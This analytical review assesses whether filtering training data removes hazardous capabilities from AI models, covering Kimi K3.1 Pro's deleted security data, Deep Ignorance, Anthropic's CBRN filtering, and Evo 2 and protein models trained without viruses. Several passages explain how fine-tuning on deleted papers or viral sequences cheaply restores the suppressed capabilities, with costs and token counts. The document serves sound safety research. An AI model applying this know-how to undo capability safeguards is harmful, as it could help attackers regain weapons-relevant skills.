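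The training data therefore did contain direct evidence for in-context learning, but it was scattered through ordinary text, in lists, tables and repeated sentence patterns. A developer who searched for documents about learning from examples would have missed nearly all of it. Removing it also means removing a common feature of ordinary writing, so this deletion is more useful for explaining the skill than for removing it.

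The translation experiment used prompts with five worked examples, so it also tested in-context learning. The model trained without bilingual documents often repeated the English sentence even after seeing five translations into German. It could still use prompts of the same form to answer questions, so it had probably not lost in-context learning in general. A translated page is itself a parallel structure, a passage followed by its equivalent in another language, and the model's training data lacked that kind.

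### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a deletion in a model much larger than any of these. Its open-weight model from July 2026, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as K3 with much more post-training (the training after pretraining). Much of this post-training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success.

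Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as this training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

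*Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the test used to compare two builds made by the same recipe, one with the security data and one without. The test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has to write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to run its own commands) and retrieve a hidden string to prove that the exploit works. It has up to three attempts and no strict limit on time or text.

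The build with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the build without it 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Guessing can't produce a working exploit, so chance is zero and the retained fraction is 81.0 ÷ 90.5, or 90%. But that figure gives the filtered build credit for what K3 could already do. The share of the improvement that survived is

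(81.0 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 83%

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a phrase quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It was not trying to bring the score down to zero. It also argued that organisations need such tools to check their own software. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, had scored 85.7%. The deletion moved K3.1 Pro from just above that score to just below it, which may have been enough for Moonshot's purpose.

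### How precise the 83% is

The four percentages suggest that the test is small. To one decimal place, they match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, which is the smallest test that could produce all four. The number of tasks could also be a multiple of 21, such as 42 or 63. But if it is 21, the security data made a difference of two tasks, and the 83% is 10 tasks out of 12. One more failure by the filtered build would lower it to 75%, and one more success would raise it to 92%. Antipov attributes the 9.5-point gap to the deletion, but on a test of 21 tasks, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

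Allowing three attempts per task also makes the builds look more alike. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt would solve a share 1 − (1 − *p*)³ of the tasks. The success rate per attempt would then be about 54% for the unfiltered build, 43% for the filtered one and 13% for K3, so the filtered build would have kept about 72% of the improvement. The tasks surely differ in difficulty, so 72% is only an illustration, but it shows that part of the 83% comes from how Moonshot scored the test.

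The tasks were also easy for the unfiltered build, which failed on only 9.5% of them, so the test had little room to show what else that build had learned from the security data. The filtered build failed on twice as many tasks. If the deletion mainly affected the hardest kinds of exploit, a harder test might have shown a much larger gap.

### Outside tests of Kimi

Moonshot released the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. Outside tests from before then leave little doubt that the model is good at this work. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

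| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 41% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general coding tasks) | 13% | 67% |

These scores measure how much better K3.1 Pro is than K3, but they don't isolate the effect of the deletion, because Artificial Analysis (2026) didn't have the unfiltered build. It also designed the Cyber Index to measure defence, so the index only indirectly measures whether a model can write exploits.

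In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes used ExploitBench to test K3's ability to attack software. The benchmark requires a model to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3's score is close to the 33.3% on Moonshot's test, although the tasks differ. As of early December 2026, the institutes do not appear to have published a similar assessment of K3.1 Pro. The open weights make one possible, but measuring the effect of the deletion would also require the unfiltered build.

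### Did Kimi assemble the skill?

Antipov reports Moonshot's explanation that better programming, better debugging and the ability to carry out long sequences of actions improve hacking even without training aimed at it. Under the multiplicative model, if an exploit took three equally difficult steps, raising the success rate at each from about 69% to 93% would raise the overall rate from 33.3% to 81.0%. The jump on Terminal-Bench makes such an improvement plausible. Debugging also includes a good part of the work of developing an exploit, since fixing a crash requires first finding the input that causes it.

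But the deletion left K3's pretraining unchanged, so the model could build the skill from whatever that pretraining included about security flaws, not just from general programming. K3's 33.3% shows that it could already write some exploits before the extra training. That training may have taught the model to use existing knowledge over a long task instead of giving it new knowledge. If so, the result is partly leakage, because the filter didn't remove direct evidence from the pretraining data.

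The filter may also have missed material in the stages it did cover, because security is hard to separate from ordinary programming. A bug report may describe a memory error without calling it a security flaw, and the patch that fixes the error shows where it was. A task to repair a crash would count as general coding, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Whether this material is direct evidence of hacking or one of its components depends on how the filter separates the two, as it did for grammar.

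K3 had the same pretraining but solved only a third of the tasks, so the pretraining data alone can't explain the 81.0%, and something in the later training must have produced the improvement. Since the filtered build kept most of that improvement, the removed security data was probably not the main cause. The remaining explanation is that general coding practice, perhaps together with security material the filter missed, built on knowledge the model already had.

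A shortage of hacking examples probably wasn't the main cause of K3's weakness, because the filtered build also had few or none and solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, as US officials have alleged. Those outputs would contain few examples of hacking because Claude's safety filters block advanced hacking requests.

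Kimi is therefore good evidence that removing specialised data late in training does little to stop a skill from improving along with general ability, but much weaker evidence that a model could learn to write exploits with no security text. Testing the second claim would require removing the security material from pretraining too. Training another version without the general debugging tasks as well would show whether the model learns the missing parts of the skill from those tasks.

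## Filtering hazardous biology and chemistry out of pretraining

Moonshot left Kimi's pretraining unchanged. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, O'Brien and colleagues filtered every stage of training to remove the kind of biology knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests.

### The two-stage filter

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To build it, the researchers had a language model extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as relevant, then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. Any document containing two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, which uses a much smaller model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to decide whether to delete it. Running both stages over the whole corpus added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

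On a test set of papers and web pages, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which are common in ordinary biology. A filter this broad removes a lot of indirect evidence as well as direct evidence.

The "strong" filter deleted every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it deleted only the flagged documents that the second filtering stage also rejected, which was 4.96% of documents. The researchers replaced those with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the second filtering stage had cleared, so that the model would still see about as much science.

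Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens during annealing. About half of the annealing text was more web pages, and most of the rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia and worked questions and answers. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they acknowledge that other open models of similar size are more capable. Even so, the pretraining runs used a computing contract worth $476,000.

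### Scores with and without the filter

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Chance is 25% on all four tests, and MMLU serves as the measure of general knowledge.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Retained (strong) | Retained (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 54% | 58% |
| WMDP-Bio, easily guessed questions dropped | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 53% | 49% |
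| WMDP-Bio, cloze version | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | about 0% | 16% |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 91% | 99% |

Both filters reduced the target knowledge far more than general knowledge. Scores on tests of everyday physical reasoning and common sense changed by less than a point. But the study's best-known result, that filtering brought the model close to chance, holds only for the cloze version of the test. On the multiple-choice version, the model kept about half of its above-chance score.

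### Why the researchers added a cloze version

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much shortcuts inflate the multiple-choice scores by giving three larger models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. The models still scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, and the researchers dropped those to make the harder set of 868.

Dropping the 405 questions didn't remove every shortcut. Subtracting them from each model's total shows that the three larger models still got between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 right without seeing the questions. The filtered models' scores of 34% and 35% on that set are hardly better. If the real baseline is 30%, the filtered models kept about a third of the unfiltered model's margin above it, not half. The baseline may be lower, because the three larger models probably guess better than a model with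 6.9 billion parameters.

In the cloze version, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, so it can't compare them or rule out the odd one. The answer with the highest probability, corrected for length, counts as its choice. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

The cloze version is closer to real use, since people who ask a model for help don't usually supply four candidate answers. It is also harsher, and can miss partial knowledge, because a model may pick the right answer from a list without assigning a high probability to its exact wording. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. With 1,076 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so if the measured retained fraction is zero, the true one could easily be 10%.

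### Fine-tuning on the deleted material

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers from the WMDP project. They made two passes through the papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The test's questions came from the same body of papers, so the data was nearly ideal for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model had been before any fine-tuning.

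For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. This method is used after pretraining and scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. The model's score returned to its original level after only a small amount of the same fine-tuning.

As a control, they also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores did not rise, while the circuit-breaking model's scores quickly recovered. This is strong evidence that filtering had prevented much of the learning, while circuit breaking had only suppressed knowledge the model still had.

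Ten thousand steps is a small obstacle in itself. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger problem for an attacker. They note that WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to put together, and suggest that good fine-tuning data alone could cost tens of thousands of dollars. How much an attacker would need is unknown.

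O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach models wrong answers by having a language model rewrite the papers with false information and adding the results to the annealing data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised a filtered model's test score. The researchers suspect that text which merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. This may also explain some of the recovery seen with the real papers.

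Filtering also seems to leave a model fairly well prepared to learn the missing subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and interleaved steps of gradient ascent, which adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model's loss, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone. A filtered model has presumably learned enough English and general science from the rest of the corpus to make quick progress with a medical paper.

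### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues ran a similar retraining test at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document with a classifier, deleted those above a threshold and drew on a larger pool of text to keep the number of documents the same. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an error of 0.4 points on each score:

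(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 67%

The reported 33% reduction is the third that was not retained. The raw score fell by 2.9 points, or about 9%. Given the errors, the retained fraction is probably between 61% and 72%.

By the same formula, the strong and weak filters in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the score on the full WMDP-Bio test by 46% and 42%. The two results are therefore much closer than "33%" and "near chance" suggest. Most of the apparent gap comes from the cloze version of the test, which Anthropic did not use.

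The two teams also set different standards for success. Chen and colleagues wanted a threshold that would lower the harmful score without lowering the harmless ones. At the threshold they chose, the model showed no significant drop on general knowledge, natural science, code or prose. By that standard, cutting the above-chance harmful score by one third is a good result, even though most of it remained. O'Brien and colleagues wanted the model to end up with little of the knowledge and to resist relearning it. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning for future work, so their experiment can't be judged by that standard.

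Anthropic's unfiltered model had also learned very little of the material. On the biology questions, always choosing the longest answer would have scored 12 points higher than the model did. Some of the model's 8.7 points above chance may have come from weaker shortcuts, which filtering wouldn't remove. If shortcuts accounted for 3 of those points, the filter removed 2.9 of the other 5.7, or about half of the real knowledge.

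Chen and colleagues also had trouble choosing a filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned model that did almost as well. When they combined the two classifiers in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which were written by language models, were too different from real training documents.

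### Why Anthropic turned to other safeguards

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company thought filtering was poorly suited to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei granted that a model without knowledge of these weapons would be no help even to someone who stole its weights.

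Wei thought more research might have improved on this, but that success would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would have made the models much less useful for science, and Anthropic was not convinced that the reduction in risk was worth it. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models look things up for themselves. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen conversations, partly because it can update them when someone finds a way around them.

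Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the community needed more evidence before deciding for or against filtering. Wei had given no scores, and it was unclear whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked how careful the filter was, whether the tests were exam questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his experience, adding general biology documents prevented most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge.

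Wei's report of small effects is plausible. It fits the 2.9-point drop that Chen and colleagues measured, and the grammar experiments give reason to expect small effects from a narrow filter that leaves closely related text in the corpus. The broad blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a larger effect.

It is harder to judge from the published results how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness to scientists. The weak filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged, but a model that scores 45% on school and college questions is no use to a working virologist even without filtering. A filter could easily leave first-year biology intact and still remove much of what a researcher would ask about. Some loss of this kind is likely, because more than half of what the blocklist flagged in testing was not relevant to the target. Measuring the loss would require a much stronger model and tests written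 for specialists.

O'Brien suggested a way to avoid the choice, at least for companies that run models on their own servers. Most people would use the filtered model, while registered biologists would get a copy trained further on the deleted documents. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with one fixed set of capabilities. The company has also worked on confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the weights that it can remove.

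The two sides disagree partly because their situations differ. Filtering is worthwhile for Anthropic only if it adds to its existing defences, while an open-weight developer may find even a partial reduction in hazardous capability useful if it survives some fine-tuning.

Little evidence has been published on either side. O'Brien thinks Anthropic's experiment broadly confirms *Deep Ignorance*, but finds it hard to reconcile either with negative results from OpenAI. According to documentation quoted by Fortune, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for its 2025 open-weight release. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, O'Brien and colleagues noted that no developer that reported filtering for safety had published how much data it removed or what effect the filtering had.

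### Evo 2 without viruses

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A genomic model predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, and a protein model such as ESM-2 fills in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Databases label most sequences by organism, so a developer can find nearly all the viral ones without guessing from keywords. Viral sequences are therefore less likely to slip through the filter than hazardous text in a web corpus.

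Evo 2 is an open-weight genomic model trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusion made the model worse at modeling those viruses' sequences and at making predictions about human viruses.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. The table gives the median perplexities. Guessing evenly among the four DNA letters would give a perplexity of 4.

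| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 fine-tuning genomes | The 12 unseen genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses that infect humans | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Most of the improvement was specific to the genomes in the fine-tuning data. On genomes outside that data, the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant. In a second test, the version fine-tuned on human viruses predicted the effects of mutations in a virus absent from all its training data. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialised tool. This is partial recovery at best, although the researchers had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance.

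Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found a clearer recovery in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. (This is Boyi Wei, not Jerry Wei of Anthropic.) They measured how well Evo 2's ranking of viral mutations matched laboratory results. Fine-tuning on viral sequences for 2,000 steps raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, whose training data included viruses. Even 0.164 is low, since a perfect ranking would score 1.

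Wei and colleagues also got a correlation of 0.159 without fine-tuning Evo 2, using a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a prediction. They take this as a sign that the model had already learned something relevant from the permitted sequences. But they fitted the probe to laboratory results for 5,600 viral mutations, which are direct evidence. When they did the same with a language model that had not trained on DNA sequences, the best correlation was about 0.10. So roughly two thirds of the probe's score did not depend on anything Evo 2 had learned from DNA.

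Fine-tuning Evo 2 on all but one virus species in a genus lowered its perplexity on the missing species, within 50 steps, to the level of harmless sequences from its pretraining data. Fine-tuning on a family with a whole genus left out lowered perplexity on that genus by about 20% in one case and not significantly in the other. Deleting a single species from the corpus would therefore achieve little unless its relatives were deleted too, which would leave the model less to infer from.

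### Protein models trained with and without viruses

Neither team had a version of Evo 2 trained on the viruses, so neither could tell how much of the lost ability came back. Maiwald and colleagues could, because they trained the comparison models themselves. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained each size on a full protein database and on filtered versions of it. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries.

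Predictions from the largest model trained with this filter had a correlation of 0.141 with laboratory measurements of mutations in viral proteins. Based on the reported gap between the two models, the unfiltered model's correlation was about 0.26, so the filtered model kept just over half of the ability. The filter made almost no difference on non-viral proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and scores for several others hardly changed.

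Some of the capability that survived filtering came from general knowledge of proteins. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models whose training data excluded viral proteins but included close relatives, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models made 99% of the unfiltered models' gain. A model can therefore improve on viral proteins just by getting better at proteins in general, but far more slowly than if it trains on viral proteins. The 36% is a rough figure (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model per condition.

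They then trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which its filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same training also raised the unfiltered model's correlation to about 0.305, so the filtered model still scored only 70% as high. On a separate set of viral tests, the extra training closed 33% of the original gap. Experiments on Evo 2 alone couldn't have shown that the training also improves an unfiltered model, because they had no unfiltered model to train in the same way.

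Fine-tuning on the deleted sequences restored nearly all of the lost capability. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, to match the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at $47 to $79. Fine-tuning also made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

Recovery took up to about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the protein models' pretraining total, whereas the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 0.06%. A longer attack might have closed the gap in those models as well, so the comparison doesn't prove that filtering is weaker for proteins than for text.

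The difference in data availability is clearer. Restoring a language model's specialist knowledge requires finding and selecting suitable papers, but most of the relevant viral sequences are already labeled in public databases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes from the two Evo 2 studies that excluding data slows or deters attackers but does not block them. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the data. They found that a filter covering only some viruses mainly weakened the model on the families it removed, so restricting data on a few dangerous families could limit what models learn about them without much effect on the rest.

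## How model size and filter errors change the result

The largest protein model in those experiments has 3 billion parameters, and the *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Anyone applying the filtering results to a model of that size has to guess how the effect changes with scale, and there are good reasons to expect it to strengthen and good reasons to expect it to weaken.

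### Two expectations about larger models

A larger model usually learns more from each document, so the few documents that a filter misses should teach it more. It should also be better at inferring what the deleted ones contained. GPT-4 inferred hidden facts more reliably than GPT-3.5, and removing translation pairs hurt an 8-billion-parameter model less than a 1-billion-parameter one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research on data poisoning, where someone plants malicious documents in a training corpus. The number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same holds for documents that a filter misses, larger models need more accurate filters. It may not hold, because a planted document typically teaches one simple association and specialist knowledge consists of many facts.

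Deletion could instead set a large model back more than a small one. Larger models also learn more from each document when the training data is unfiltered, so they would lose more if this holds for the deleted documents.

Filtering can remove a larger share of a capability from a large model than from a small one and still leave the large model more capable. On a hypothetical test where guessing scores 0%, suppose a filter lowers a small model's score from 40% to 30% and a large model's from 80% to 50%. The small model keeps 75% of its unfiltered score and the large one keeps about 63%, so by this measure filtering works better on the large model. Yet the filtered large model still scores higher than the unfiltered small one. A developer who worries about what people could do with the large model should care more about its 50% score than about the 63% it retains.

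### Labelling single tokens

The most detailed evidence on size comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to show hazardous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, because most documents contain some medical text. By their classifier's count, only about 23% of the documents in their educational web corpus had no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18%, so at least 59% of documents passed it with some medical text, often just a few words. The document filter also removed a lot of non-medical text, since only half of the text in the documents it flagged was medical.

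Filtering tokens requires a label for each one, and the same word may need different labels in different places ("virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security). Rathi and Radford got their labels by applying a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2 9B. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. Language models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and 600 of these passed a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of those 600 features responded to it very strongly. To label whole phrases like "insert the catheter" and not only the last word, the researchers also counted a neighbouring token if at least one of the features responded to it, and repeated this step until the labels stopped changing.

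Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the labels for about 8 million tokens to train a classifier that needs less compute. It uses two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so it accounts for the words on both sides of each token. On web text, its F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for an off-the-shelf model. F1 balances missed tokens against wrongly flagged ones and has a maximum of 1.

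The last step is filtering, which the researchers did in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original word. Masking keeps sentences intelligible but may let the model learn something about medical words from their context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

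With 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering worsened predictions of medical text equally, token filtering consistently worsened predictions of biology text less.

### Compute slowdown

To compare models of different sizes, they calculated how much training the filter had in effect cancelled out:

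compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text

The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering, and was larger for token filtering at every size. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The paper plots the slowdowns for the smaller models but doesn't give the figures.

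These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave each model an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 corresponds to a model √30, or about 5.5, times smaller. The largest document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters would. For token removal, the slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. That is well below the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000 appears to depend on extending the unfiltered curve beyond the models it was based on, and I would trust it less than the direction of the trend.

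Loss can also overstate how much capability filtering removes. A model that was never trained to predict "catheter" will give the word a very low probability even if it can interpret the rest of the sentence. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that raw loss makes masking look more effective, so they also tested their largest models on questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. On common health questions, another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering caused a smaller drop.

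When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model correctly answered that it comes from food, but listed the wrong bacteria. It had evidently learned the link between botulism and food from text that the filter did not remove, perhaps pages about food safety.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Kimi K3.1 Pro, where the deletion began only after pretraining.

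The gap widened with size in two other series of models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) trained language models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. Relative to unfiltered models, the larger filtered models kept up their general performance but learned the excluded material less well. Maiwald and colleagues found the same for protein models, where filtering clearly affected the prediction of viral mutations only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. The gap also grew throughout training, and they suspect longer training would have widened it further. Commercial developers often train for much longer than these researchers did.

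Filtering did not stop models from improving in any of this work. Rathi and Radford's filtered models got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. The filtered model in the invented scores above also improved, from 30% to 50%.

### Fine-tuning larger filtered models

A widening gap might make the capability harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi, who also filtered medical text, measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in thousands of tokens. The last column is for document filtering combined with their own method, which also trains the model to be worse at medical text.

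| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 130 | 160 | 390 |
| 224M | 120 | 180 | 470 |
| 521M | 120 | 180 | 1,580 |
| 1,030M | 100 | 230 | 2,090 |

With document filtering, the number of tokens needed to restore the capability fell slightly as the models became nine times larger. At the computing speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, 100,000 tokens take the largest model about two seconds. With token filtering, the number needed rose with model size, but part of the rise at the largest size may come from a stricter filter, which removed 20% of tokens rather than the 15% removed at smaller sizes. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and caution that their trends may not hold for larger models or for hazardous capabilities.

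Restoring protein models' lost ability to predict viral sequences got harder as the models grew. The largest model needed at least three times as much compute as the one with 650 million parameters, mostly because larger models use more compute to process each token. The larger models learned faster per step, but they started further behind, which more than cancelled out this advantage. Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer tokens. The language models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* were also more resistant to fine-tuning at larger sizes.

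The disagreement may come from the amount of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same number of tokens, whereas Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more text, including more of the medical text that the filter missed. The studies also differed in the performance that a filtered model had to match. The unfiltered language model had learned medicine from web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the style of medical papers. At present, a bigger compute slowdown is poor evidence that a model will resist fine-tuning.

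### The 1% that a filter misses

Suppose 100,000 documents in a corpus help explain a dangerous technique. A filter that catches 99% of them would leave 1,000. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents in its test set, and at that rate 2,000 would remain.

Developers usually train larger models on larger corpora. If the corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of subjects, it contains a million relevant documents, and the same 99% filter misses 10,000 of them. The filter would have to catch 99.9% to miss only 1,000. Many of the extra documents will repeat each other, so a model doesn't learn ten times as much from 10,000 as from 1,000, but the larger set is more likely to include the rare documents that explain a difficult step.

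It also matters which documents the filter misses. A filter that catches 99% of the documents on a large subject might still miss a thousand. If those are scattered at random, they may leave gaps throughout the subject. But if the filter works badly on Portuguese or on scanned lecture notes, they could include a complete course.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels before filtering. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping 5% of its labels raises the error rate to about 15%, rather than 16%, because some flips correct mistakes. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases in this error rate made filtering much less effective. Once the error rate was high, further errors made little difference, presumably because the filtered data already contained most of the text needed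 to learn the capability.

Random flips are probably harsher than a real classifier's mistakes, because they let through obviously medical text as often as borderline text, whereas a real classifier tends to miss the borderline text. However, random flips also spread the errors evenly, so the experiment doesn't test the more worrying case in which a filter misses a whole topic.

### Filtering more than the target

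A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags anything even slightly suspicious. If, for example, this removes 99.9% of the target text and 40% of all other text, the target becomes about 600 times rarer relative to the rest of the corpus.

Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn what it needs from the harmless text that remains. In their experiments, as models grew, more aggressive filters brought them closer to the goal of being poor at medicine and good at everything else. But those filters also made the models worse at both. The largest model had 521 million parameters, so the claim that scale will make up for the lost text is still largely a prediction.

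Better classifiers would reduce the need for such crude filtering, but good labels are hard to get for dangerous subjects. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that a stronger model trained on a weak model's token labels was more accurate than the weak model. When they did the same with labels for whole documents, the stronger model was less accurate than the weak one.

### Near-duplicates and fragments

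A filter can find every copy of a passage and still leave the passage in the corpus in another form. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) studied this using word-for-word repetition, the strictest kind of recall. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did so for about 77,000 documents and the largest for about 176,000.

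Researchers deleted a set of 50-token passages wherever they occurred in the training corpus and retrained from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages. The researchers searched the corpus for a random selection of those the models could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one. A filter that looks for exact matches misses a copy with one changed character or a different line break.

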